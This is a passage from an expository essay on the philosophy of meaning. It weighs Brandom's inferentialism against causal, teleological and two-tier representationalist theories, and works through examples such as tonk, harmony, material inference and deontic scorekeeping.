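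Scorekeeping is also something people do, so Brandom might argue instead that he can define the basic notions of his semantics entirely in terms of what people do and are permitted to do. This would be an advantage over Davidson, who does not claim it for truth, but MacFarlane doubts that Brandom has it. It is hard to say what someone who is committed to a claim is committed to doing. They cannot be committed to asserting everything that follows from it, because infinitely many claims do. Brandom compares commitments to strikes in baseball, which affect what players may do but are themselves only items in the score. MacFarlane imagines players who write sentences in the red and yellow columns of a notebook instead of speaking of commitments and entitlements. They would be playing Brandom's game, but no one would think that a sentence in the red column was itself an obligation.

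Brandom starts by explaining commitment in terms of action. To take Tom to be committed to a claim is to be willing to punish him if he turns out not to be entitled to it. But entitlement also needs explaining. MacFarlane thinks that unless Brandom can explain it without circularity, his commitments and entitlements are connected with practice in the same way as Davidson's truth, by their place in a larger theory. If he is right, the demand that a theory of meaning explain correct use does not favour inference over truth conditions. It counts only against representationalists who explain reference without mentioning use, and they may reject the demand.

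### What would be the case

In the example where only Felix wears a collar, the inference from "wears a collar" to "is a cat" never leads from truth to falsehood, and neither does the inference from "is a cat" to "is a mammal". But if Rex the dog had worn the collar, the first inference would have failed and the second would still have held. Someone who could not tell these inferences apart would not fully understand the word "cat".

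Brandom thinks this is a problem for anyone who treats descriptive words as labels. Labels apply to things that are actually there, but the difference between the two inferences depends on what would be true of things in other circumstances. He adds, following Kant and Sellars, that the difference matters as much for "red" and "horse" as for a theoretical word such as "mass". It is not clear how horses causing people to say "horse" could account for the difference.

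To explain what "horse" means, Fodor and Dretske appeal to laws and to what would cause people to use the word, as well as to actual horses. Brandom objects that they rely on words such as "law" and "would" without trying to explain what these words mean. They could answer that they are explaining "horse", and that explaining "would" is a separate task. But if they take observational words such as "horse" as the model for concepts in general, they will eventually have to show that the model fits "would" as well.

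Other representationalists have a better answer: they count an inference as good only if it holds in every possible situation. Brandom grants that the semantics of possible situations gave philosophers in the empiricist tradition much more powerful tools, and he names David Lewis as their leading figure. So his argument is strong against the idea that describing is labelling, but weak against theories that explain meaning by truth conditions across possible situations. He can still ask what makes a speaker's word stand for horses in all those situations, most of which she will never encounter. But an inferentialist who hopes to explain truth conditions also has to answer this question, because it is about how words get their truth conditions.

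Brandom uses this argument partly to answer an objection to his own approach. Logicians can easily define "and" by rules of inference, and he proposes to understand other words the same way. A critic could compare him to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Brandom replies that reasoning about what would happen is essential to ordinary descriptive words, so there is some reason to look for their meaning in their role in reasoning. The argument shows that a word with no role in inference would not mean what "horse" means. But Brandom says this claim ought to be uncontroversial, because representationalists think that what a word stands for determines which inferences with it are good.

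### Does good inference presuppose truth?

Brandom and his critics agree that good inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. Fodor and Lepore think this is enough to refute him. They argue that good inferences preserve truth, and truth is a relation between symbols and the world, so nobody can understand good inference before understanding that relation.

This argument is incomplete as it stands, because a necessary connection between two notions does not show which one explains the other. Brandom needs a way to say which inferences are good without already using the notion of truth.

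Fodor and Lepore argue in a footnote that Brandom cannot explain what makes an inference good without relying on truth. Europeans long inferred "It is white" from "It is a swan". They were committed to the inference and their society approved of it, but it was a bad inference because there were black swans in Australia. If good inferences are the ones people accept, then this was a good one. If they are the ones people ought to accept, it is natural to say that people ought not to have accepted this one because it leads from truths to falsehoods.

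Brandom takes the second option. By "inference" he means the inferences people ought to make, which may not be the ones they are disposed to make. He also grants that nothing can stand in inferential relations unless it represents something, or in his words, "There is no inference without reference". A reductive inferentialist claims that expressions could have inferential roles without reference, and that one could build reference out of those roles. On Brandom's own, expressive inferentialism, we can describe the use of language entirely in terms of inference, and use this description to understand what it is for words to represent. So the existence of black swans can make an inference bad, and a theorist can still explain what that means by describing how people correct one another about swans.

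This removes the appearance of a contradiction, but Brandom still has to show that his explanation is correct. Fodor and Lepore challenge it on incompatibility. They would say that two statements are incompatible if they cannot both be true. For Brandom, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Consider "The coin landed heads" and "Nobody has any evidence about how the coin landed". Both could be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could be entitled to claim both. A representationalist can easily explain why they are compatible, while Brandom has to show that his definition does not make them incompatible.

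Brandom argues that inference does not reduce to truth. One of his arguments, which he credits to Michael Dummett, is that two systems of logic can have all the same logical truths and still disagree about what follows from what. Another uses Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts the premises of a good argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise adds this to his premises and still refuses to draw the conclusion. Accepting more truths therefore does not give someone the ability to infer. But Fodor and Lepore can agree with all of this, since they use truth to explain what makes an inference good, and do not say that a person infers by adding truths to a list.

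### Reasons on both sides

Brandom doubts that there is a decisive argument for either order of explanation at this level of generality, and he calls the available considerations "at best probative reasons, not dispositive ones". One reason to begin with sentences is that only sentences can make claims, but people also understand sentences they have never met before, which is a reason to begin with words. Starting with what people say or think makes sense if we want to know what it is to grasp a meaning. But a claim could not have the content it does, or perhaps any content, unless it could be true or false, which is a reason to start with representation.

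Brandom recommends working out particular theories in detail and then judging them by how well they explain all these things. This is sensible, but it makes McDowell's criticism more pressing. McDowell observes that Brandom's proposal is still largely a programme, so how well it is motivated matters more than Brandom has acknowledged. A finished theory that explained reference, truth and the meanings of ordinary words would not need an argument that its rivals had started in the wrong place.

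## How do representational theories work now, and do they escape the charge?

Brandom charges that representationalists use representation to explain meaning but leave representation itself unexplained. Since the 1970s many of them have tried to explain it, usually by starting with thoughts. If they can say what makes a thought a thought about horses, they can add that the word "horse" is about horses because people use it to express such thoughts. Representationalists often assume that people think in mental symbols, and they write the names of these symbols in capitals. HORSE is the symbol in a person's brain, whatever its physical form, that she uses to think about horses.

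### Causes and mistakes

The mental symbol HORSE need not look like a horse, and resemblance would not be enough to make it mean horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy that looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The simplest causal theory treats mental symbols the same way, so HORSE means horse because horses cause HORSE as a matter of natural law.

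Paul Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content* (1991) that this theory leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose a woman sees a cow at dusk and takes it for a horse. The cow has caused the symbol HORSE in her mind. If a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, and cows at dusk reliably cause HORSE, then HORSE means "horse, or cow at dusk", and her thought was true. The same reasoning would turn any other mistake into a truth. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the theory adds an "or" to the meaning of HORSE that does not belong there. The problem arises even when nobody is mistaken, since seeing a saddle may also make someone think of horses.

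Counting only what causes HORSE in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view, does not solve the problem, because saddles make people think of horses in daylight too. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a period of training fixes what HORSE means. A teacher shows the learner horses and corrects her errors until HORSE responds only to horses, and nothing that happens later can change its meaning. Fodor objected that if a cow had wandered past at dusk on the last day of training, it would have caused HORSE, so the training fits "horse, or cow at dusk" just as well. If we reply that the teacher meant her to learn about horses, we are using the teacher's thoughts to explain the learner's.

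Fodor's own answer is that some of these causal connections depend on others. Cows cause HORSE only because they sometimes look like horses, and horses cause HORSE. If horses stopped causing HORSE, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because the woman bought better glasses, horses would still cause it. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, HORSE means horse if it is a law that horses cause HORSE, and if everything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and not the other way round. Saddles fit this pattern too. The dependence has to hold at a given time, so it does not matter if she first learned about horses from pictures of ponies.

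Robert Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, argues that this works only if we choose the imaginary situations carefully. Cows at dusk cause HORSE because they have a horsey look. If horses stopped causing HORSE because horsey looks no longer affected the woman, cows would stop too, as Fodor needs. But if horses stopped because a disease had changed their appearance, a cow at dusk would still look the way horses used to look and would still cause HORSE. So we have to imagine one kind of change when we ask about horses and another when we ask about cows. Cummins has no conclusive argument against this, but he doubts that the result explains why HORSE means horse. He suspects instead that the cow's effect on HORSE counts as secondary because HORSE already means horse.

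A neuroscientist with an electrode could presumably also produce HORSE in someone's brain, whether or not horses could. If so, not every cause of HORSE depends on horses, and Fodor's condition fails for actual people. He offers it only as a sufficient condition for meaning, so it could be correct even if nobody met it. But then it would not explain what our thoughts mean, and Mark Greenberg, in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* (2006), argues that we cannot consider only hypothetical thinkers who satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that give a symbol its meaning from the rest.

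Brandom complains that causal theorists use words such as "law" and "would" without explaining them. The complaint applies especially to Fodor's theory, which compares laws to explain why a thought is about horses. Boghossian notes that Fodor rejects the usual analyses of laws and offers none of his own. It is also hard to see how Fodor could explain the concept LAW as he explains HORSE, since laws, unlike horses, do not appear in front of us and cause us to think of them.

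### What a signal is for

Teleological theories explain mistakes by appealing to biological functions. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Similarly, a state of an animal's brain could have the function of responding to predators, and responding to a shadow would then be an error because the state would fail to perform that function.

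It can be hard to say exactly what the function is. Dretske gives the example of a sea bacterium that cannot live in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it guide it down into the oxygen-free mud, but someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw it up into water with oxygen, where it dies. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

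Ruth Millikan explains what a signal means by looking at how animals use it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on her theory, the splash means there is danger here now, because diving helped the beavers' ancestors only when there was danger. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. Snapping helped their ancestors only when they caught food, so according to Millikan the signal in the frog's brain means there is frog food there. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it as food.

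Karen Neander disagrees about the frog. Scientists who study vision suppose that an animal's visual system represents what it can see, such as size, shape and movement, before it represents anything it cannot see, such as whether something is nutritious. On this view the frog represents something small, dark and moving, and it is right about the pellet. Paul Pietroski supports this kind of criticism with a story about imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation allows some of them to see red, which they like so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so natural selection favours them. On Millikan's theory their new brain state means that there are no snorf about, although they may never have seen a snorf and would follow a red flag into a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this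 result, but it seems more natural to say that they see red, and that seeing red happens to keep them safe.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that theories like these explain only a limited kind of relation between an animal and its surroundings. According to Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Hutto and Myin require a theory to account for states that can be true or false, and that represent a thing in one way and not another, as a person can think of Venus as the morning star and not as the evening star. The beaver's splash seems to meet the first requirement, since a beaver may splash when there is no danger. The dispute about the frog suggests that the second is harder to meet with functions alone.

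### Horses and democracies

Causal and teleological theories do best with things that affect the senses in a characteristic way, but democracies do not look like anything in particular. Depending on what someone already knows, a ballot box, a newspaper or a book about Athens could make her think of democracy or of dictatorship.

Fodor discusses a similar case, the thought of a proton. Nobody can see a proton, but physicists have instruments and theories that make them think of protons when protons are there. Fodor says that only the reliability of this connection matters, and that a theory of meaning does not have to explain how the connection works. Cummins replies that we understand how it works only by supposing that physicists draw inferences from what they know, and therefore that they already have thoughts with content. He compares Fodor to someone who explains "caloric", the fluid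 that scientists once identified with heat, as whatever a lighted stove adds to a pan of water, which picks something out without telling us what it is. Inferentialists can welcome this reply, because it makes reasoning the link between the word "proton" and protons.

Functions do not help much with "democracy" either. Learning, like natural selection, can give mental states new functions, but it is unclear what the thought that Athens was a democracy has regularly helped people to do. New thoughts raise a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing carrots for horns. If nobody has ever wanted this before, the desire as a whole has no history that could give it a function, so its content must come from simpler parts, such as the concepts of trees and carrots. Some teleological theorists therefore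 limit their theories to simple representations and hope that others can explain how the rest are built from them.

### Shuffling the animals

Inferential theories have the opposite problem. "Democracy" plausibly gets its meaning from its connections with "vote", "law" and "government", but unless something also connects these words with the world, we can change what they all stand for at once without changing the connections between them. Chalmers thinks that this problem, and the failure of causal and teleological theories to cover words like "democracy", explain why work on the subject nearly stopped in the mid-1990s.

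The shuffle that made "Felix" name Rex, "Rex" name Polly and "Polly" name Felix left every sentence true or false as before because each general term came to apply to the replacements of the animals it had applied to. An animal belongs to any given set exactly when its replacement belongs to the set of its members' replacements.

The same method works for relations. If Rex chases Felix and nobody else chases anyone, "chases" originally stands for the pair (Rex, Felix). After the shuffle it stands for (Polly, Rex). "Rex chases Felix" is still true, because "Rex" now names Polly and "Felix" now names Rex. Sentences with "not", "if" and "every" keep their truth values too. We can shuffle the animals the same way in every possible situation, so inferences that hold in all of them will still hold.

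Three animals can be arranged in six ways, counting the one that leaves them as they are, and inference alone cannot determine which is correct. But suppose that perception ties "has feathers" to Polly, so that we may not change what it applies to. The shuffle above then makes "Polly has feathers" false, because "Polly" now names Felix. Only the usual arrangement and the one that swaps Felix and Rex remain. If perception also ties "barks" to Rex, the swap makes "Felix barks" true, although speakers reject it, so only the usual arrangement is left.

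| Words that perception ties to animals | Arrangements that keep every truth value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| "has feathers" | 2 |
| "has feathers" and "barks" | 1 |

So if a few words have a settled application, inference can settle what many others stand for. In a larger world we would need enough of these words to tell any two things apart.

Brandom can use this answer too. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, he says he thinks inferences between sentences are enough to give meaning only to logical words and perhaps some mathematical ones. The rules for "red" also allow people to apply it when they see something red, without inferring this from anything. A shuffle that made "red" apply to green things would break those rules. Brandom counts applying the word in this way as part of its role, whereas a representationalist thinks that seeing red already represents something as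 red, and that this explains why applying the word is correct.

Even words for what we perceive may be less settled than the table suggests. Whenever a cow affects our eyes, so do an attached part of the cow and a brief stage in its life. Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argues that neither causal nor teleological theories can pick out contents as precise as those we ordinarily ascribe to thoughts.

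### Two tiers

Some philosophers now combine the two kinds of theory. They use causes, functions or conscious experience to explain a small first tier of representations, and reasoning to explain nearly all the rest, which form a second tier. Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) covers only the perceptual tier. Nicholas Shea did something similar for representations below the level of belief. Robbie Williams accepts Neander's theory and adds that, given what a person's perceptions represent, her other thoughts have whatever contents make her most rational. Adam Pautz proposes a similar second tier but bases the first on conscious experience. Chalmers argues that these second tiers are largely inferential, since making a person rational mostly means making her inferences good.

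His own version develops an idea that Carnap published in 1955. Carnap suggested that we can find out what someone means by "horse" by describing many possible cases to her, or showing her pictures, and asking whether each one is a horse. The possible cases she would count as horses make up what he called the intension of her word. She does not need a definition to judge the cases. Philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is noon. Almost everyone agrees that she does not know it is noon, although no one has found a definition of knowledge that almost everyone accepts.

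We could ask about "democracy" in this way by describing a country where every adult may vote and the losers give up power, and then one where whoever counts the votes wins. But the listener has to understand our description, so Carnap's method cannot give every word its meaning at once. It needs some words or pictures that already have content, which the first tier supplies.

Chalmers makes this more precise with the notion of scrutability. A sentence S is a priori scrutable from a description D if someone could know "If D, then S" by reflection alone. He argues that every truth is scrutable in this way from a description he calls PQTI. P contains all the truths of microphysics, and Q contains the truths about conscious experience. T is the claim that there is nothing more, and I specifies which person is "I" and which time is "now". No one could read such a description, so the thesis is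 about an ideal reasoner.

The reasoner can also consider descriptions that are not true. Given a description of her surroundings in which the clear liquid in the rivers and taps has some other chemical composition, XYZ, she should conclude that water is XYZ. Given a true description of Earth, she should conclude that water is H₂O. Chalmers calls the pattern of these answers the word's primary intension, and it provides a truth condition for each sentence that contains "water". If the words in the descriptions are connected with the world, "water" is too.

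So far, this describes what "water" means but does not explain why it means that. It seems natural to say that "If D, then S" is a priori because of what S means, and then scrutability cannot explain meaning. Chalmers therefore also considers the inferences that people are actually disposed to draw. He would collect those that people find compelling without relying on any further evidence, and assign each word the intension that makes these inferences as reliable as possible in every situation. For "knows", they might include these:

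- If something is false, nobody knows it.
- If a person does not believe something, she does not know it.
- If she has a justified true belief, she knows it, unless something overrides this.
- If she was right only by luck, this normally overrides the rule about justified true belief.

Someone who draws these inferences can classify the woman with the clock without a description of the whole universe. But Chalmers needs a way to say which inferences count. People who are disposed to infer "unmarried" from "bachelor" may also be disposed to infer "untidy", and he cannot exclude "untidy" by saying it is not part of the meaning of "bachelor". He regards this as the most serious objection to his theory and is "far from entirely confident" that anyone can answer it. Fodor and Lepore asked Brandom much the same question.

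Chalmers also relies heavily on the first tier. Saul Kripke pointed out that a person has only finitely many dispositions to add numbers, so her dispositions do not seem to settle what she means by "plus" for sums too large for her to consider. Chalmers replies that we can define addition using "successor", the relation of each whole number to the next, and he puts "successor" in the first tier. This explains "plus" only if something else gives "successor" its content for all the numbers.

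Chalmers's list of possible basic concepts includes colour, space, time, "I", "not", "number", "law" and "good". He suggests that we get some of them, such as colour concepts, through acquaintance, a direct awareness of things that he doubts we can explain in physical terms. Others, such as "not" and "law", may get their content from their place in reasoning. This partly answers Brandom's complaint about "law", but with an explanation like the one Sellars and Brandom already favoured.

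On this version, representationalists do not entirely escape the charge. Chalmers deliberately leaves acquaintance unexplained and says a partial explanation is enough for him. Neander tries to explain the perceptual tier in terms of functions, so the charge does not apply to her in the same way. But her theory does not cover "democracy", and representationalists who extend it to such words rely on reasoning.

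### Is the first tier a neutral base?

Rorty denied that we have any neutral base from which to check our vocabularies against the world. Representations that do not depend on the rest of our vocabulary look very much like such a base, but a base that settles what words are about need not also justify beliefs. If Neander is right about the frog, its signal is about small, dark, moving things because of the history of frogs, and the frog does not need to justify anything. Biologists describe this history in their own vocabulary, but, as with Captain Cook's charts, an explanation does not have to be neutral.

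Sellars argued that having a sensation is not yet knowing a fact. Neander can agree, since a signal can have a function without amounting to knowledge. Chalmers is closer to the view Sellars attacked. He suggests that when someone sees a shade of red and judges that it is there, the step from experience to judgement may be justified a priori, and that this step also gives her concept its content. A follower of Sellars would ask how an experience can be a reason for someone who has not yet classified what she sees. Chalmers could reply that the experience already represents the colour as being there, but part of their disagreement is whether anything can represent this without concepts.

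Scrutability brings Chalmers even closer to the idea Rorty rejected, that there are common rules for reaching agreement. If every truth can be worked out by reflection from truths in a basic vocabulary, two ideal reasoners who shared that vocabulary and meant the same by their other words could settle any dispute once they agreed on the basic truths. Quine would deny that there are enough a priori truths for this, and Chalmers has argued at length that Quine was wrong.

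Even if Chalmers is right, ideal reasoners would still need to find out which basic truths hold. Galileo and Bellarmine could have agreed about which movements of bodies would make "The Earth moves" true. They disagreed about whether scripture was evidence about those movements, and sharing a basic vocabulary would not have settled that.

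## How could rules of inference give words their meaning?

On Chalmers's view, reasoning connects words such as "democracy" with the world. Inferentialists give reasoning a much larger role, and their best evidence for it comes from logical words such as "and". Nothing in the world corresponds to "and" in the way that Felix corresponds to "Felix", yet children learn to use it well.

In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen defined logical words by pairs of rules. An introduction rule gives the grounds for a sentence that contains the word, and an elimination rule gives what one may conclude from such a sentence. If p and q are any two sentences, the rules for "and" are:

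- Introduction: from p together with q, infer "p and q".
- Elimination: from "p and q", infer p, and likewise infer q.

People who reason by these rules understand "and", at least as logicians use it, and the rules also settle its truth conditions. Suppose that good inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. If p and q are both true, "p and q" must be true, because it follows from them by the introduction rule. If either is false, "p and q" must be false, because otherwise an elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. (The arguments for "or" and "not" take more work.) So for "and", one can explain inference first and truth afterwards, as Brandom proposes to do for language in general.

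### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior raised an objection by inventing a word. "Tonk" has the introduction rule of "or", so we may infer "p tonk q" from p alone. It has the elimination rule of "and", so we may infer q from "p tonk q". Starting from a sentence about Felix, we can then reason as follows:

1. Felix is a cat.
2. Felix is a cat tonk the Moon is made of cheese. (From 1, by the introduction rule.)
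3. The Moon is made of cheese. (From 2, by the elimination rule.)

"Tonk" lets us infer any sentence from any other in two steps, so in a language that contains it there is no longer a difference between good and bad inferences. Prior concluded that stating rules for a word is not enough to give it a meaning.

Nuel Belnap replied that a pair of rules for a new logical word is acceptable only if it licenses no new inferences between sentences of the old language. Logicians call an addition that passes this test a conservative extension. "And" passes, because anyone who inferred "p and q" from its grounds already had p. "Tonk" fails, because it licenses the step from Felix to the cheese, a bad inference between two sentences of the old language. Dummett used "harmony" for the right fit between the grounds for using an expression and the consequences of using it. For logical words, he took harmony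 to be passing Belnap's test.

A representationalist would instead say that tonk fails because no truth condition fits its rules. If p is true and q is false, the introduction rule requires "p tonk q" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. Brandom has to justify Belnap's test without mentioning truth. He does so by appealing to the purpose of logical words, which he thinks is to let people state the inferences that already give other words their content. A word that altered those inferences could not do this. He adds that two logical words can each be harmless alone but cause inconsistency together, so a pair of rules gives a word its meaning only within a particular language.

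### Grounds and consequences

Dummett extended Gentzen's model from logical words to all other words. Any expression has circumstances in which it is correct to apply it, which correspond to an introduction rule, and consequences of applying it, which correspond to an elimination rule. According to Brandom, whoever uses the expression endorses the inference from the circumstances to the consequences.

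A theory of meaning goes wrong if it considers only the grounds for applying a word or only the consequences of applying it. Suppose a woman owns an infallible gadget that lights up near anything gleeb. She can sort things into gleeb and not gleeb, but she has no idea what she is saying about a thing when she calls it gleeb. A recruit may know that a soldier who is AWOL is liable to arrest, but he does not understand the term unless he also knows that a soldier becomes AWOL by staying away without permission. Sentences can also share their grounds and differ in meaning. If "foresee" expresses only a confident expectation, an author who is in a position to say "I will write a book about Hegel" can equally well say "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". But only the first implies that there will be a book, since the author could foresee writing it and still be hit by a bus tomorrow.

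Dummett's example of disharmony in an ordinary word is "Boche", an old slur for Germans. The ground for applying it is that someone is German, and the consequence is that he is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. People who reject this inference cannot say that there are no Boche, because that would deny that there are Germans. Nor can they say that there are Boche but they are not cruel, because calling people Boche already implies that they are cruel. They can only refuse to use the word. Brandom thinks Oscar Wilde gave the right reply when a prosecutor asked whether something he had written was blasphemy, which was that "blasphemy" was not one of his words. Those who refuse a word still understand it, so understanding a word cannot require accepting the inference, and it is enough to know what the word's users commit themselves to.

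Adding "Boche" to a language is a non-conservative extension, meaning that it lets speakers draw conclusions they could not have drawn before. Dummett seems to suggest that this is what is wrong with the word. Brandom disagrees, because outside logic, licensing new inferences just means that a word has some content of its own. Scientists introduced the concept of temperature with certain ways of measuring it and certain consequences of the measurements, and it too allowed new conclusions. Brandom objects to "Boche" because the inference it licenses is indefensible.

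So harmony for ordinary words cannot be a formal test. Dummett found personal identity especially hard. We have criteria for whether the woman in the dock is the person who signed the cheque, and we attach consequences to the answer, such as whether she is responsible. If the consequences could be derived from the criteria, people who used other criteria would be making a factual mistake, but if the two were unconnected, those people would merely prefer another concept. Brandom thinks that anyone convinced by Quine should reject this choice between fact and convention. In his view, we have to debate case by case whether to endorse the inference, alongside the rest of our beliefs. This is plausible, but it means that an inferentialist cannot say in general which rules are good.

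### Is there always a hidden premise?

The step from grounds to consequences is usually a material inference, which is good because of what its words mean. Many philosophers deny that material inferences exist. They treat "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" as shorthand for an argument with a hidden premise, "If it is raining, the streets will be wet". With that premise supplied, the argument has the form "p; if p then q; so q", and it is good because every argument of that form is good.

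Sellars called it a "received dogma" that material inferences, which depend on the meanings of nonlogical words, are really logical inferences with an unstated premise. He listed six views of material rules, from his own view that they are as essential to meaning as the rules of logic to the view that supposed material inferences are only habits of association, "concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". One of Brandom's several reasons for siding with Sellars is that we can define formal goodness in terms of material goodness. Suppose we hold some words fixed, such as the logical ones. An inference is good because of its form if it is good and replacing the other words never makes it bad. "Felix is a cat and Felix is hungry, so Felix is hungry" stays good under every replacement. "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, so Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" becomes bad if we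 replace "west" with "north", so it is not good because of its form. Brandom notes that we could hold theological words fixed instead and get inferences that are good because of their theological form.

He also asks what we gain by crediting everyone with a hidden premise. A child who has not yet learned the word "if" may expect wet streets when it rains and protest when someone predicts dry ones. Her ability to tell good inferences from bad ones explains this behaviour. To add that she silently believes a conditional credits her with a grasp of logic that shows up nowhere else. (Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who kept adding conditionals to his premises and never drew the conclusion, is a warning against relying on hidden premises in any case.)

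A defender of hidden premises can still supply one for every inference that Sellars calls material, so these arguments do not show that the view is false. A stronger objection is that the premise is hard to state. "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" is false of streets under an arcade. A true premise would have to be something like "If it is raining and nothing unusual prevents it, the streets will be wet", and nobody can list everything that might prevent it. It seems easier to say that the inference is good by default and that further information can defeat it. It is a separate and harder question which of these inferences belong to a word's meaning and which merely reflect what people know about weather.

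### Keeping score

Brandom explains the notion of correctness in these rules by breaking it down into commitment and entitlement. A person can have either without the other. Someone who guesses that the train will be late is committed to that claim but not entitled to it. Someone who reads the departure board and says nothing is entitled to a claim that she has not made.

Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. Nothing stops a person from making both claims, but she is then entitled to neither. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom uses these notions to distinguish three inferential relations:

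- Some inferences preserve commitment, as deductions do. Whoever is committed to "The swatch is scarlet" is committed to "The swatch is red".
- Some inferences preserve entitlement, as good inductions do. "It is day and we are outside" ordinarily entitles a person to "The light is good", but an eclipse would remove the entitlement.
- One claim incompatibility-entails another if everything incompatible with the second is incompatible with the first. Whatever rules out "red" also rules out "scarlet". The reverse does not hold, because "The swatch is crimson" rules out "scarlet" but not "red".

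In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom describes the significance of a speech act as the change it makes to the commitments and entitlements that people attribute and acknowledge. In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Simonelli (2023) writes the rules for such changes as instructions for filling in a scorecard. For example, anyone committed and entitled to both "The ball is red" and "The cube is pink" is entitled to "The ball is darker than the cube".

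Suppose that Ruth and Carl are choosing paint. A pink card hangs on the wall, and both have said that it is pink. Carl has read the order form and has said that the swatch, which is still in its envelope, is green. Ruth opens the envelope by the window and says, "The swatch is scarlet." Carl knows that she sees colours well. This is the score as Carl keeps it:

| Speaker | Time | Committed to | Entitled to |
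|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Before | The card is pink | The card is pink |
| Ruth | After | The card is pink; the swatch is scarlet, red and darker than the card | All of these |
| Carl | Before | The card is pink; the swatch is green | Both of these |
| Carl | After | The card is pink; the swatch is green | The card is pink |

Carl adds three commitments to Ruth's score for her one sentence. The first is "scarlet" itself. "Red" follows from "scarlet", and "darker than the card" follows from "red" together with what she said earlier about the card. She could not now call the swatch green without contradicting herself. Carl is still committed to "green" because he has not taken it back, but he has lost his entitlement to it, since a look in daylight is better evidence than an order form. He can withdraw his claim and repeat Ruth's. If someone asks him why he thinks the swatch is scarlet, he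 can refer them to Ruth, who has to justify the claim.

Ruth's score is slightly different because she stopped counting Carl as entitled to "green" as soon as she opened the envelope, before she said anything. Unlike in baseball, no official scoreboard settles such differences. Brandom later uses them to explain reference.

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom cannot be right to compare commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. Carl's case gives a simple reason to agree. If a set of rules is consistent, people are permitted to do whatever the rules oblige them to do. But Carl is committed to a claim to which he is not entitled, even though the rules are consistent. Laurier also doubts that commitment is a normative notion. Brandom can drop the comparison and keep the scorecard, but he must then use it to explain what a commitment is without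 relying on the more familiar notion of a duty.

### Looking at red things

Ruth did not infer that the swatch was scarlet. She looked. If she had drawn the conclusion from other claims, those claims would have needed support too, and at some point people have to be able to say what they see. Brandom distinguishes three forms of inferentialism, which differ in what they make of this:

- Weak inferentialism: a sentence would not mean what it does unless at least some of its inferential connections were as they are.
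- Hyper-inferentialism: connections between sentences are sufficient to determine what a sentence means.
- Strong inferentialism: inferential connections are sufficient if we count material inferences, incompatibilities, and also the circumstances and consequences of using a word that are not themselves sentences.

Most representationalists can accept the weak form. Hyper-inferentialism is true of "and", since the rules for that word involve only other sentences. But it looks hopeless for "red", since a person who understands "red" must also be able to apply it to things she sees.

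Brandom therefore defends the strong form. He imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people avoid anything associated with death. They call a thing white when they see that it is, and then avoid it. Seeing and avoiding are not sentences, but by using the word, people endorse the step from one to the other, and Brandom counts this step as inferential in a broad sense. Many commentators have replied that this stretches the word "inferential" too far.

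Simonelli has a more serious objection. A strong inferentialist needs a rule such as "If someone sees a red ball, she is entitled to 'The ball is red'" to help explain what "red" means. But we have to know what it is for a ball to be red in order to apply the rule, so the explanation is circular. A representationalist doesn't face this problem, because she can say that "red" stands for the property of being red, and her semantic theory isn't meant to explain that property.

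One can escape by giving up the promise, as Michael Kremer and McDowell do. They hold that inference and experience both contribute to content and that neither explains the other. Simonelli instead gives up the rule about seeing and argues that Brandom never really had one. On this reading, observation enters the theory through inferences that a scorekeeper makes about other people. Suppose that Carl has now seen the swatch for himself. His reasoning about Ruth goes like this:

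1. The swatch is scarlet, the light is good, and the swatch is in front of Ruth. So she is positioned to see that it is scarlet.
2. Ruth is an adult, and nothing suggests that she is colour-blind. So she is a capable perceiver of colours.
3. So she sees that the swatch is scarlet.
4. Seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it. So she knows that the swatch is scarlet, which means that Carl scores her as committed and entitled to the claim and accepts it himself.

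Every step leads from claims to claims, so the theory never has to relate a claim to a red thing. The rules mention red things only inside sentences whose meaning they are meant to explain, such as "Ruth sees that the swatch is scarlet". As written, the rules do not cover the original scene in the shop, where Carl could not use the reasoning in step 1 because he had only Ruth's word for the colour. We can easily cover it by adding a rule that leads from "Ruth says that the swatch is scarlet" and "Ruth is a reliable judge of colours" to "The swatch is scarlet". Brandom already relies on an inference of this kind, and it too relates only claims to claims.

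The charge of circularity seems less damaging than Simonelli thinks. We use "and" to explain "and" when we state Gentzen's rule that someone committed to p and committed to q is committed to "p and q". This doesn't make the rule useless, because people can follow it without first stating it. A strong inferentialist could say the same about "red", since children learn to call red things red before they can describe what they are doing.

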